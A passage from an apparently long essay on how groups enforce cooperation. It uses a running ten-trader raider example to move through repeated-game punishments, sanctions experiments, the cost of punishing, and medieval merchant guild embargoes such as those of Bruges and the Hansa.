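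A cheat gains 2 today, getting 5 instead of 3, and loses 5 in the next round, getting −2 instead of 3. Cheating brings no net gain if 5δ ≥ 2, so the discount factor δ must be at least 2/5. A player who stays out of the war also gains 2 today, getting 0 instead of −2, and loses 5 in the next round, because the players fight again when they could have been cooperating. The same condition therefore keeps both players in the war. Grim trigger needed a discount factor of 1/2, so the short punishment works on less patient players. Mistakes also do less damage. With δ at 0.9, each player loses 4.5 from a false alarm, compared with 18 under grim trigger.

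The punishers accept their losses because refusing would only prolong them, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, made it a general principle that a complete set of rules must specify punishments both for departing from the agreed conduct and for departing from a punishment already under way. According to passages quoted in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2010), the best punishments are much harder to describe when they fall unequally on the parties, as a boycott does.

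All of this assumes that the players cannot renegotiate after a raid. The ten parties lose 18 a year during the boycott, and all of them would be better off ending it. The raider can promise to behave and point out that continuing the boycott won't undo the raid. A raider that foresees this will expect a shorter boycott. If the nine others announce a three-year boycott but usually end it after two years, the raider's expected loss is 3.85, which is less than it gains by raiding.

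One remedy is to make punishing benefit the punishers. In 1989 the economist Eric van Damme studied strategies for the prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cheats must then cooperate for a round while the other player defects. The injured player gets 5 in that round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation, and so has no reason to forgive early. The cheat gains 2 and then loses 3 one round later, which deters cheating if players are patient enough that δ is at least 2/3, a higher threshold than grim trigger requires.

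A fine would do the same for the nine. If the raider paid them 7 a year for three years while trade went on, its expected loss would be 4.27, still more than the 4 it gains, and the group as a whole would lose nothing. The raider would pay to avoid the boycott. But the nine would then profit from convictions, which would give them a reason to convict innocent parties.

### Starting small

Communities that manage shared land or water for generations often begin with penalties far too small to satisfy Becker's condition. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared many such communities and found that those that lasted tended to use graduated sanctions, which start low and rise with the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record.

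Margaret McKean studied Japanese villages that shared mountain land. The villages set dates for cutting grass and wood and sent out patrols to catch anyone who started early. For a minor offence, the patrolman took some cash or saké on the spot. For a worse one, the village kept the illegal harvest and held the offender's tools and horse until he paid a fine. If he persisted, it could cut off contact with him and, as a last resort, banish him. In the village of Hirano, a patrolman once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles before the opening date. They needed the poles to save their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. The village had them make a donation to the school. Expelling thirty households for a mistake that was partly the headman's would have done far more damage than the early cutting.

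In such a village, even a small fine shows the offender that the patrols work, so he can trust that his neighbours are not cheating him either. It also warns him that the next offence will be punished more heavily.

A light first punishment makes sense when offences are easy to detect, each does little harm, many come from error or need, and the offender will still be there to punish next time. The ten traders can't easily detect raids. If they catch one raid in four and only warn the raider the first time, it will on average make four demands and collect 16 before it is warned. A severe first punishment is also better when one offence could be irreversible or could leave the offender too strong to punish for a second offence.

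### When people rarely meet twice

In a large society, the person who was cheated may never meet the cheat again, and the cheat's next partner may not know what happened. Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that cooperation is possible in theory even if each member knows only their own experience. This works through contagion, the spreading collapse described earlier. The cheat's partner starts defecting too, each of the two then causes another person to defect, and so on. In a population of 1,000, there are hundreds of defectors within about ten rounds, and the original cheat finds almost nobody left to cooperate with.

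A patient first victim might prefer to keep cooperating, to slow the collapse, instead of defecting in turn. Glenn Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) avoids this problem by having the community occasionally restart cooperation, at moments set by a random signal that everyone can see. The restarts make the punishment mild enough that starting a collapse is barely worse than cooperating. Once a collapse has begun, defecting is the better choice, because others are defecting too. The restarts also make the breakdown caused by an occasional error temporary instead of permanent.

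A few people who always defect are enough to undo the result. Wolitzky describes a theorem, also proved with Sugaya, in which each member has a small fixed chance of being such a person. If the population is large and nobody can recognise anybody, cooperation then disappears, however patient the others are. The number of people who always defect varies by chance, so a rational member who cheats looks like one more of them. The others would behave in almost the same way whether or not that member cheated, so the cheating goes unpunished.

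Recognising faces helps only if the same two people meet often. If they don't, each meeting reveals one fact about one person, and checking on everybody takes about as many meetings as there are members. By then, a cheat has long since profited. Gossip makes cooperation possible again under fairly mild conditions, because two people who meet can tell each other the standing of everyone they know about.

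Evidence from villages and towns suggests that people rely on such ties. Wolitzky cites a study of western Kenya by Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty, in which school committees in ethnically diverse areas put less pressure on parents who were behind with their fees, and the schools were worse funded. Diverse areas may differ in other ways, but experiments in Kampala support the same conclusion. Players there favoured members of their own ethnic group only when the recipient could see who they were.

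Online markets replace gossip with ratings, which also have weaknesses. A seller with a bad reputation can escape it by returning under a new name, unless newcomers have to accept worse terms until they earn trust. People who fear revenge also rate dishonestly. On eBay, sellers often answered a bad rating with one of their own, and in 2008 the company stopped letting sellers give buyers negative ratings.

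The record also has to show why a party acted as it did. If traders learn only that one of them refused to deal with another, they cannot tell a boycotter from a cheat, and may punish the people who enforce their rules. Traders therefore need to share each party's standing, and a party should not lose good standing for refusing to deal with someone in bad standing.

### When larger attacks are easier to detect

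An attacker may fear discovery. Security experts overlook this possibility when they argue, as they often do, that attackers have the advantage because a defender must succeed every time and an attacker only once. The IRA boasted of this advantage after its bomb nearly killed Margaret Thatcher in Brighton in 1984.

Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, used the fear of being caught to deter cheating in cryptographic protocols. They studied parties that want to compute something together without revealing their data, such as two hospitals counting the patients they have in common. A covert adversary is a party that will cheat if it expects to get away with it. Their protocols guarantee that if a method of cheating succeeds with probability s, the honest party detects it with probability at least εs, where ε is called the deterrence factor. In one design, one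 party prepares ten encrypted copies of the computation and the other opens nine at random to check them. A party that tampers with one copy escapes detection only if that copy is the one left unopened, so ε is about 9/10.

This guarantee can be combined with Becker's condition. Cheating has an expected gain of sg and an expected loss of at least εsL, so the adversary loses on average if εL > g, whatever the value of s. The adversary cannot make cheating worthwhile by choosing a more cautious method, because caution reduces its expected gain and its risk in proportion. These protocols are also much more efficient than ones that prevent cheating altogether, because they accept some risk of undetected cheating.

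For others to join in punishing a cheat, the victim has to convince them that the cheating happened. *Calling out cheaters* adds a certificate that a victim can publish as proof without revealing their own data, and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. Its inventors believe that fear of exposure would then make even a small chance of detection enough to deter cheating, but this is true only if exposure seriously harms the cheat.

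In the work of Aumann and Lindell, the chance of detection rises with the chance that the cheating succeeds. A related argument from computer security is that attacks with more steps are more likely to be discovered. In 2009 the analyst Richard Bejtlich described an "intruder's dilemma", later also called the attacker's dilemma, in which defenders need to notice only one trace of an intruder inside their network. If each step of an intrusion has an independent 5 per cent chance of giving it away, an attack with one step is discovered 5 per cent of the time, one with ten steps 40 per cent, and one with fifty steps 92 per cent. This assumes that defenders recognise the trace and act on it, which is hard when their systems also produce thousands of false alarms.

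Detection that rises with the size of an attack may still not deter the largest ones. Suppose the raider threatens several parties in the same year, each raid has a separate one-in-four chance of discovery, and any discovery brings a three-year boycott:

| Parties raided at once | Gain | Chance of discovery | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 44% | 9.6 |
| 3 | 12 | 58% | 12.7 |
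| 4 | 16 | 68% | 15.0 |

Raiding four parties is worthwhile for an attacker even though raiding one is not, because the gain grows with each victim while the chance of discovery cannot exceed 100 per cent. The penalty therefore has to grow with the number of victims too. If every discovered raid adds three more years to the penalty, the expected loss from raiding four parties rises to about 19.8, and the attack is no longer worthwhile. Even a growing penalty does not deter an attacker that cannot be hurt, or one whose first attack leaves nobody able to punish it.

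### What punishment can sustain

A group that meets all these conditions can enforce its rules, but the rules may be bad ones. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, modelled groups whose members tend to copy whoever does well. Punishing only cheats is fragile, because members who cooperate but leave the punishing to others avoid the burden of doing it. A more robust strategy is to punish both cheats and anyone who fails to punish them. If the penalties are large enough, nobody gains by departing from this strategy, so it persists once it is common. This result does not depend on the enforced conduct helping anyone, so the same strategy can sustain any behaviour that burdens the individual.

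Suppose the ten traders have a custom that each must burn goods worth 1 every year. For a year, they boycott anyone who skips the burning and anyone who keeps trading with that person. Skipping saves 1 and costs 9, as long as the others obey the custom, so all ten burn their goods and together earn 80 instead of 90. Duelling may have lasted for a similar reason. A gentleman who declined a challenge risked his place in society, and friends who stood by him could be risking theirs.

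Enforcement alone, then, does not make an order positive-sum, and could even help the raider. If the parties boycotted anyone who refused to pay the raider, and anyone who kept trading with those who refused, each victim would lose less by paying the 4 than by losing its trade. The raider's income would then be as secure as an honest trader's.

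## Who bears the cost of punishing

Suppose the ten traders have a good rule against raiding and always know who broke it. Somebody still has to enforce it, and each party that boycotts the raider for a year gives up 1 in lost trade. If the raider keeps making its yearly demand for 4, that costs each of the other nine 4/9 a year on average. Suppose also that one year's boycott would teach the raider to stop for good. If all nine join, each pays 1 this year and saves 4/9 in every later year, which is worthwhile if

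4/9 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 9/13.

That corresponds to an interest rate of about 44 per cent, so all but very impatient parties would vote for the boycott.

But not all nine have to join the boycott. The raider gained 4, and five boycotters already make it lose 5. A sixth would lose 1 and change nothing, so it would rather keep trading. Benefiting from the order that punishment creates while leaving others to do the punishing is called second-order free riding. As *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (2017) explains, punishing cheats is itself a collective task, so it can fail for the same reason as the cooperation it protects.

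A party would join the boycott if it knew that exactly four others would, because otherwise the raids would continue, but it rarely knows this. If δ is 0.9, an end to the raids is worth 4 to each party, so joining is worthwhile only if the chance of being the needed fifth is above one in four. When each of the other eight is 50 per cent likely to join, the chance that exactly four do is 70/256, or about 27 per cent, which is barely enough. When each is 80 per cent likely to join, it falls below 5 per cent, because there will probably be enough boycotters anyway. It is just as low when each is 20 per cent likely to join, because there will probably be too few. A party therefore has equally little reason to help whether it expects the others to enforce the rule or expects them not to.

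### Punishing those who fail to punish

The boycotters could also shun anyone who keeps trading with the raider. A party that stayed out of the boycott would then save 1 and lose up to 8. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod called this kind of rule a metanorm, a norm that requires people to enforce other norms. Boyd and Richerson's strategy of punishing both cheats and those who fail to punish them uses the same idea.

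Axelrod simulated punishment among 20 agents. An agent could defect to gain 3 points, which took 1 point from each of the others. Any agent that saw the defection could give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector. Agents differed in boldness, meaning how much risk of being seen they would accept, and in vengefulness, meaning how often they punished defections they saw. The most successful agents left the most copies in the next generation. Vengeful agents lost points by punishing, while everyone benefited from the order they maintained, so vengefulness tended to die out and defection took over. Axelrod then let agents also punish those they saw fail to punish a defector, again giving up 2 points to take 9. With this change, cooperation took hold in all five of his 100-generation runs.

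Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's model of norms and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, by which time the norm had usually collapsed. Once agents have become timid, they defect only when others are very unlikely to notice, so others are also unlikely to notice an agent that lets a defector off. Because punishing lowers an agent's own payoff, lenient agents do better at little risk, and they multiply until too few agents punish and defection returns. Raising the gain from defecting from 3 to 10 made the norm survive in almost all runs, because agents took more risks and so exposed lenient agents more often.

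Axelrod's penalties for leniency were also very harsh. In a single round, an agent could lose up to 171 for defecting and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the penalty for leniency and the punisher's loss from imposing it to a tenth of their original values, the norm collapsed quickly. They quote two other researchers, who observed that people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting, but seldom at those who didn't complain about the lateness. A later replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod's results but found that metanorms can fail between groups of unequal power.

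The ten traders would have the same problem after a long peace. If nobody has raided for twenty years, nobody has had to boycott, so the traders can't tell which of them still would.

### Waiting until enough others will join

A party risks less if it can find out who else is willing before it acts. The traders could draw up a boycott pledge that takes effect only with five signatures and lapses if a signatory withdraws. A trader who signed would lose nothing if too few others did, and with exactly five signatures, every signatory would be needed. People deciding whether to defy a ruler often need similar assurance that others will join them.

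In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) modelled how this kind of caution could evolve in groups of 18 that stay together for 25 rounds on average. Members who are willing to punish signal it at the start, at some loss to themselves, and punish only if enough others have signalled too. Each punisher loses much less when more take part, because a badly outnumbered target can rarely hurt anyone. When four punish together, each loses a sixteenth of what a lone punisher would, so their combined loss is a quarter of the lone punisher's.

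If the rule requires four punishers, groups get about two-thirds of the gains they could get with higher thresholds. Second-order free riders survive in this model without taking over. A punisher does better than a free rider only in a group with just enough punishers, where losing one would end enforcement. As punishers become common, more groups have more than they need, and the advantage shrinks until the two types do equally well.

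Getting punishment started is harder. In groups of unrelated people, a population with no punishers is also stable, because the first few signal at a loss and find nobody to join them. When Boyd and colleagues assumed the slight relatedness they estimated for hunter-gatherer groups, rare punishers could spread if cooperation produced four times what people contributed, but not if it produced only twice as much. Signaling also has to be burdensome enough to deter liars, who would sign the pledge to start a boycott and then keep trading. *A Narrow Road to Cooperation* (Boyd and Mathew 2007) discusses another model, in which punishers can spread from small numbers because people may opt out of the common project and live on their own.

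The assumption that each punisher loses less as more join in fits a fight better than a boycott. Each trader that shuns the raider loses 1 however many others join, so ten boycotters would together lose twice as much as five. Without that reduction, punishers have to be much more common before the strategy can establish itself. Offenders can also organise, an objection stated in the title of a later book chapter, *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014).

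### Paying into a common fund

Five of the nine could boycott the raider while all nine share the cost. The five would lose 5 in trade in total, and a fund could repay them in full if each of the nine paid in 5/9, though each would rather not pay. With the fund, the boycott would be worthwhile for any δ of at least 5/9, compared with 9/13 when all nine stop trading.

An enforcement fund makes second-order free riders easier to find, because a missed yearly payment is visible even when nobody cheats, whereas a failure to punish is visible only when somebody does. Karl Sigmund and three colleagues built on this difference in a 2010 model comparing punishment by individuals with "pool punishment", in which members pay for an enforcer in advance. Individual punishment is cheaper, because nobody has to pay for it when nobody cheats, but pool punishment prevails in the long run if the enforcer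 also fines members who haven't paid. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons* (2012) tested this with volunteers. Most participants chose the pool when those who cooperated but didn't pay for punishment received the same fine as defectors.

People may be most willing to pay for enforcement when they distrust one another. In an experiment that Toshio Yamagishi published in 1986, members of four-person groups could pay into a fund for fining whoever contributed least to their common project. Participants who had described themselves as distrustful tended to pay more into the fund than trusting ones.

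Someone still has to set up the punishment fund, and in models of very large populations this rarely happens, because second-order free riders, who don't pay into it, do better than the first people who do. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) found that a similar fund that rewards cooperation can get enforcement started and then fade away, but this helps only if someone supplies the rewards.

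The traders could instead protect only those who pay. A party that refused would save 5/9 once, but could then expect to lose 4 every year, because it would be the only one the raider could safely rob. This gives everyone a strong reason to pay, but it leaves anyone too poor to pay unprotected, and the arrangement could easily become a protection racket.

A group can also leave punishment to particular members. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let players transfer their power to punish. Groups that could do this kept cooperating because members who did not want to punish gave their power to those who did, while punishment among equals failed to sustain cooperation. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) found that groups left punishment to their strongest member without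 discussing it, even when that member lost money by punishing. Relying on the strongest member saves effort, but it also makes the group depend on the good will of the member best able to take from it by force.

### Rewarding those who punish

A party that boycotts the raider can gain more trade than it loses if others prefer to deal with those who stood up to the raider. Experiments that Jillian Jordan and colleagues published in 2016 provide some evidence that people reward punishers in this way. Participants entrusted more money to someone who had paid to punish a selfish stranger, and punishers were in fact more trustworthy. Punishing raised participants' trust less when the punisher could have helped the victim instead.

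Rewards can also attract the wrong punishers, or make honest ones look greedy. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) paid outsiders to punish selfish players. The punished players then gave less to others, apparently because a penalty from someone who profits by it doesn't show that the conduct was wrong. Groups failed to notice this and offered money for severe punishment, which reduced their own earnings. This is an argument for a fund that repays boycotters for the trade they lose but pays no bounty.

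Reputation may also lead people to protect only themselves. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012) found that participants were not especially likely to punish people known for cheating others. They used a bad reputation mainly as a warning about whom to avoid. If everyone has something to fear from the raider, avoidance alone is enough to produce a boycott, but a party that the raider would never dare to rob has no such reason to stay away.

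### Experiments on punishing at a loss

These remedies all give people a reason to punish. Experiments suggest that many people will do it without one.

In an early study, published in 1992, Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had groups of eight students share a resource that behaved like a fishery, in which each person's investment reduced the return on everyone else's. Groups that could neither talk nor fine one another obtained about 21 per cent of the possible gain. When students could pay to fine one another, the figure rose to 37 per cent, but fell to 9 per cent after subtracting the fines and the cost of imposing them. Groups that could talk first and chose to adopt fines obtained 93 per cent, or 90 per cent after the same deductions. Agreeing on a rule made fines much more useful, partly because groups then needed few of them.

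These groups stayed together for an unknown number of rounds, so a selfish player might have fined others to get better treatment later. Fehr and Gächter designed their public goods game to exclude this motive. Their 112 students gave the following average amounts out of 20 tokens:

| | No punishment | Punishment possible |
|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Same group for ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |

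Players punished the lowest contributors most heavily. In groups that stayed together, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of that round's earnings. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible, so players seem to have expected others to punish. One explanation is anger, which Fehr and Gächter link to an older idea that emotions make threats believable. A cheat who expects anger can't count on the victim to decide that revenge isn't worth the money.

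In a second experiment, published in 2002, no two of the 240 students met twice. Each unit a player spent on punishment took three from the target, and 84 per cent of players punished at least once. Sigmund (2007) points out that a punisher in this game may reform a free rider, but only the free rider's future partners will benefit.

These punishers had still been in the same group as the free rider and had lost money. In 2004, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher studied third-party punishment, in which the punisher is not the victim. One player had 100 points and could share them with a second player who had none. An observer had 50 points, and each point the observer spent on punishment removed three from the first player. About 60 per cent of observers punished players who gave away less than half. But at the average penalty, it would have taken more than one observer to make selfishness unprofitable.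 In a version with the prisoner's dilemma, nearly half of the observers punished a player who had defected against a cooperator.

The willingness to punish extends beyond students in rich countries. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* reports experiments in 15 populations, all of which showed some willingness to punish, though to very different degrees. But punishment is not always useful. *Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) found that some groups punished generous members as much as selfish ones.

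A boycott is also weaker than most laboratory punishment. In the 2002 game, each unit a player spent on punishment took three from the target, while a trader who gives up 1 takes only 1 from the raider. Nikos Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann varied this ratio in a 2008 experiment and found that contributions were higher when punishment took more from the target per unit spent. When the ratio was too low, punishment did not stop cooperation from declining, and it left groups poorer than they would have been without it. Because the traders' ratio is low, many of them have to join the boycott for it to work.

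### When punishment is worth its cost

Higher contributions don't guarantee higher earnings, because the punisher and the target both lose money. In a short experiment, these losses can cancel out the group's gains from cooperating. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton therefore had groups of three play for either 10 or 50 rounds. Over 10 rounds, the possibility of punishing raised contributions without raising earnings. Over 50 rounds, groups that could punish earned clearly more than groups that could not. They did most of their punishing early, and after that the threat of punishment was usually enough to keep members contributing.

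Players in the games of Gächter and colleagues started each round with fresh tokens. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) suggest that where losses carry over from one round to the next, the damage from early punishment could cancel the benefit of a longer game. For example, a village that burns a cheat's boat has fewer fish to share for years.

People don't always see the advantage of punishment at first. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 students choose in each of 30 rounds between a group with penalties and rewards and a group without them. Only about a third chose the group with penalties in the first round. By the end more than 90 per cent were in it, and they contributed almost everything they had. Most newcomers also began to punish, although they could have left it to others. Punishing cost them little by then, because few free riders were left.

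The strongest contrary result comes from games between two players. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) had 104 college students from the Boston area play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In some games, players could also pay 1 unit to take 4 from their partner. This option raised cooperation from 21 to 52 per cent of moves in one version of the game and from 43 to 60 per cent in another, but it did not raise average earnings. The players who earned the most tended not to punish, and punishing often provoked the partner to punish back.

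Players who punish tend to earn less partly because of bad luck, since a player who meets a defector has more reason to punish and earns less anyway. Players in pairs can also defect in return, which costs them less than punishing and hurts no one else, while players of a public goods game can't target a defector this way. The ten traders are in a group, but each can stop trading with the raider and keep trading with the others. Their boycott is therefore closer to what the winners did than to the penalty the winners avoided.

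A more general problem for these experiments is that punishment may do little for cooperation when its targets can retaliate. When Nikiforakis let players strike back at whoever had punished them, contributions fell about as fast as they did without punishment. *Punishment*, a 2019 review, notes that most studies that found a benefit had prevented targets from retaliating. It also cites a comparison of 18 societies, which found that punishment raised cooperation more where people were richer and trusted one another more, and which found signs that journals were more likely to publish favourable results. A raider that can attack its boycotters one at a time is more like Nikiforakis's players, who could retaliate, than Fehr and Gächter's anonymous free riders.

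### Punishment outside the laboratory

In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala questioned whether people outside the laboratory often make sacrifices to punish others. He accepted that experiments show people are willing to do so. But in anthropologists' accounts of small societies without police, he found few cases of individuals making a serious sacrifice to punish a cheat on their own. People more often gossiped about, mocked or avoided the offender, or moved away. When they did use harsher penalties, they usually acted together, so that none of them lost much. Guala took laboratory punishment as evidence of how people feel about cheats, but as little evidence of how real communities keep order.

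Bowles, Boyd and colleagues replied in *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly* that disciplining offenders is essential to cooperation in many such societies and often costs the punishers something. Two of them, Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd, had published some of the best evidence the year before. They studied the Turkana, a herding people of about half a million in East Africa who had no central authority to organise their wars. Turkana men raided neighbouring peoples for cattle in parties of several hundred. Most members of a party were neither relatives nor everyday companions, and each risked his life for a benefit that others would share. A man could do better for himself by turning back early or hanging back when the shooting began.

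Mathew and Boyd collected accounts of 88 raids and found that some men deserted or acted as cowards, and that the community often punished them. Women, elders and men of the offender's age first criticised him. If people agreed that he deserved worse, his age-mates could tie him up and whip him, or make him give up an animal. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* (2026) uses the case to illustrate how third parties can punish together without necessarily having a public fund or a published list of penalties, a middle ground between private retaliation and a legal system.

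The study counters Guala on one point by showing that people in a large society without police went beyond gossip and avoidance, imposing physical and material penalties on men who had let down comparative strangers. It gives weaker evidence that punishing was a serious burden on the punishers. They acted in a group, after the community had largely agreed, and they may have been compensated with an animal to eat. This fits Guala's claim that real punishment is usually collective and places little burden on each person, and it resembles Boyd's model more than Fehr and Gächter's game. The study also does not establish how many more men would have deserted without punishment, because Mathew and Boyd had no similar community without sanctions to compare.

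The traders may not need anyone willing to make a large sacrifice, as long as they can agree that the raider did wrong and act at the same time. But the Turkana used their sanctions to keep men in raiding parties, and the neighbours whose cattle they took would have been safer if more of those men had been free to stay at home.

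## How many weak parties can restrain a strong one

The boycotts so far worked because the raider needed its partners as much as they needed it. Suppose the raider has grown strong, so that its trade with each partner is still worth 1 a year to the partner but only 0.3 to the raider. If all nine partners boycott it for a year, it loses 2.7, less than the 4 it extorts. Ignoring any delay, a two-year boycott takes 5.4 from it, which is enough to deter it. But if three partners keep trading, they each save 1 a year, and the raider loses only 3.6 over the two years, which is again less than it extorts. The other six could continue for a third year, but by then each would have given up 3 while the three who kept trading had given up nothing, and more of the six would probably desert.

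The raider can therefore succeed without defeating the coalition if it finds three members who would rather trade. Medieval merchants had much the same problem with the rulers of the towns they visited.

### Why a ruler could rob one merchant safely

A ruler gains by promising foreign merchants safety, because they bring goods and pay tolls. Once they have arrived, he can save money by not protecting them, or he can take their goods. In or shortly before 1241, after a quarrel over a loan in the English town of Boston, local merchants broke into the lodgings of a group of Flemings, beat them and took the silver cups from their table. King Edward I complained in 1283 that poor protection was keeping merchants away from England.

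Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argued that merchants needed guilds because one cheated merchant's refusal to return to a town is too weak a threat once trade has grown. In their model, x identical merchants bring a town trade worth f(x) a year, which rises with x and peaks at an efficient number of merchants. The town charges a toll τ and spends c on protection, both as shares of the value of trade, so an honest town earns (τ − c)f(x) a year.

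For example, let f(x) be x(2,000 − x)/1,000. The efficient number of merchants is then 1,000, and their trade is worth 1,000 in total, or 1 each. If one of them leaves, the total falls by only 0.001, because the others take over nearly all his business. Suppose the town charges a 10 per cent toll and spends half of it on protection. The town saves 0.05 at once by leaving one merchant unprotected. If he never returns, it loses 0.00005 a year, which adds up to 0.00045 with a discount factor of 0.9.

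More generally, when a town abuses a small share of its merchants and only they stay away, its net gain is that share multiplied by

cf(x) − δ/(1 − δ) × (τ − c) × x × f′(x),

where f′(x) is what one more merchant adds to the total. At the efficient number f′(x) is zero, so the town gains by abusing a few merchants however patient it is.

The victim's friends might stay away too. In the example, if ten merchants leave for each one abused, the town loses 0.045, still less than it saves. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, Greif's later chapter on the model, proves that such a boycott fails at the efficient level of trade when there is a very large number of small merchants, whatever fixed number leave for each victim.

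A guild can instead call all 1,000 merchants away, which would lose the town 50 a year, or 450 in all. Even if the guild has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of hearing about an abuse, the town's expected loss is 0.45, nine times what it saves. The town now has to consider what the average merchant is worth to it, as well as what the last one adds.

But calling an embargo isn't enough. When most merchants stay away, the few who still come are valuable to the town, so it has good reason to treat them well, and they know this. In the example, the town could credibly promise fair treatment to as many as 941 merchants, each protected only by his own threat to leave. Total trade would then be 996.5 instead of 1,000, so the embargo would do the town little harm.

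A guild therefore needs power over its own members. Many guilds had exclusive trading rights in their home town, and expelled members lost the profits from them. Flemish rules of 1240 barred any merchant of Ypres or Douai who defied a joint decision from selling, lodging or eating with the rest, and set a fine of 5 shillings for anyone who ignored the ban. The fine was a metanorm, like those Axelrod simulated. Genoa also watched its merchants closely during its embargo of the Persian city of Tabriz. In 1343, a Genoese merchant fell ill on the way to China and went home by the shortest route, which passed through Tabriz. His father had to answer for this before the city's board of overseas trade, which accepted the excuse because the son had carried no goods.

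### The embargoes of Bruges

German merchants who traded in Bruges, in Flanders, took about a century to build an organisation of this kind. In 1252 the town granted them privileges, and they set up a Kontor, an office run by aldermen they elected. Bruges kept breaking its promises, and in 1280 the Germans moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg, along with most of the other foreign merchants. They returned two years later under a new agreement. Bruges then kept its word to the Italians and the Spanish but not to the Germans. Greif argues that this was because the Kontor could bind only the Germans who were in Bruges at the time, and had no power over merchants at home in Germany who might see an embargo as a business opportunity.

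The German towns acquired that power in a different dispute. In 1284 they stopped exporting grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway because Norwegians had plundered a German ship. Bremen refused to take part, and the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor. The Germans embargoed Bruges again from 1307 to 1309, without the other foreigners. This time, Bruges agreed to charters that it respected for about forty years.

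Relations broke down again around 1350, when Bruges refused to compensate the Germans for losses they had suffered in Flanders during the war between England and France. In 1356 the Hansa, the league of German trading towns, held its first general assembly and took control of the Kontor. Two years later it embargoed Bruges and threatened to permanently expel any town or merchant that disobeyed. Bruges tried to split the merchants by offering privileges to individual towns. Kampen, a non-member, accepted them, but Cologne, a member, refused. In 1360 Bruges came to terms.

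These events fit the model well, especially the years after 1282, when the same town treated well-organised foreigners better than badly organised ones. But there are only a few such episodes, and other things besides the Germans' discipline may have changed between 1280 and 1307. Elsewhere, formal organisation was neither always necessary nor always sufficient. Around 1050, the Maghribis, Jewish traders who had no guild, responded to an extra tariff in Sicily by sending their goods to Tunisia, and the ruler dropped the tariff after a year. Genoa was well organised, and its embargo led the ruler of Tabriz to promise compensation and good treatment. But when the merchants went back, robbers killed many of them and took goods worth 200,000 lire.

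In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) accept that guilds could protect trade, but argue that a guild must be able to limit its membership and does not need to discipline its members. This is hard to reconcile with the Hansa's threat of 1358, which suggests that its leaders expected some towns not to comply.

The larger dispute is about who gained from the guilds. *Social Capital and Collusion* points out that several well-known claims about the economic benefits of close-knit groups rest on the guild model. Its co-author Sheilagh Ogilvie, an economic historian, has argued that guilds mainly enriched their own members and the rulers who sold them privileges, at the expense of outsiders and customers. Greif replies to the general charge of monopoly that powerful rulers would hardly have helped foreigners organise a cartel against them, but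 would have supported an organisation that made the rulers' promises believable and so brought in more trade. On Ogilvie's account, however, a ruler might welcome a cartel that paid him well.

The Hansa protected German merchants from robbery, but it was also a danger to other people. Greif accepts that once its members were safe, it used its power to crush rival traders. Its embargo of Norway also caused a famine, which must have hurt many Norwegians who had taken no part in plundering.

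### Divide and rule

Bruges offered favours to some towns to break the embargo. A ruler can also take from one group and use part of the proceeds to buy another group's support. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, used a game between a sovereign and two groups of citizens to study why rulers respect rights. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, based a laboratory game on it with these payoffs:

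| | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler abuses nobody | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| The ruler abuses both groups and neither resists | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| The ruler abuses A, pays B, and neither resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| The same, but only A resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| The same, but both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The ruler takes 6 from A, half of which is lost in the transfer. He keeps 2 and gives B the remaining 1. Each group loses 1 if it resists, and resistance succeeds only if both do.

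A ruler who abuses both groups gives them a reason to resist together, because each would have 7 if both resisted and has only 2 if neither does. A ruler who abuses only A is safer. B has 9 if it does nothing and 7 if it helps A defeat him, so a selfish B does nothing. A expects this and doesn't resist, since resisting alone would only lose it 1 more. The three together have 19 instead of the 22 they would have without the abuse, but this is an equilibrium because none of them gains by changing only its own choice.

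Repetition gives B a reason to help. Weingast considers a rule under which each group resists any abuse of either, as long as the other has always done the same. If a group ever stands aside, resistance ends for good and the ruler abuses both. By standing aside, B gains 2 today, getting 9 instead of 7, and loses 6 in every later round, getting 2 instead of 8. It therefore does better to help A if

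6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/4.

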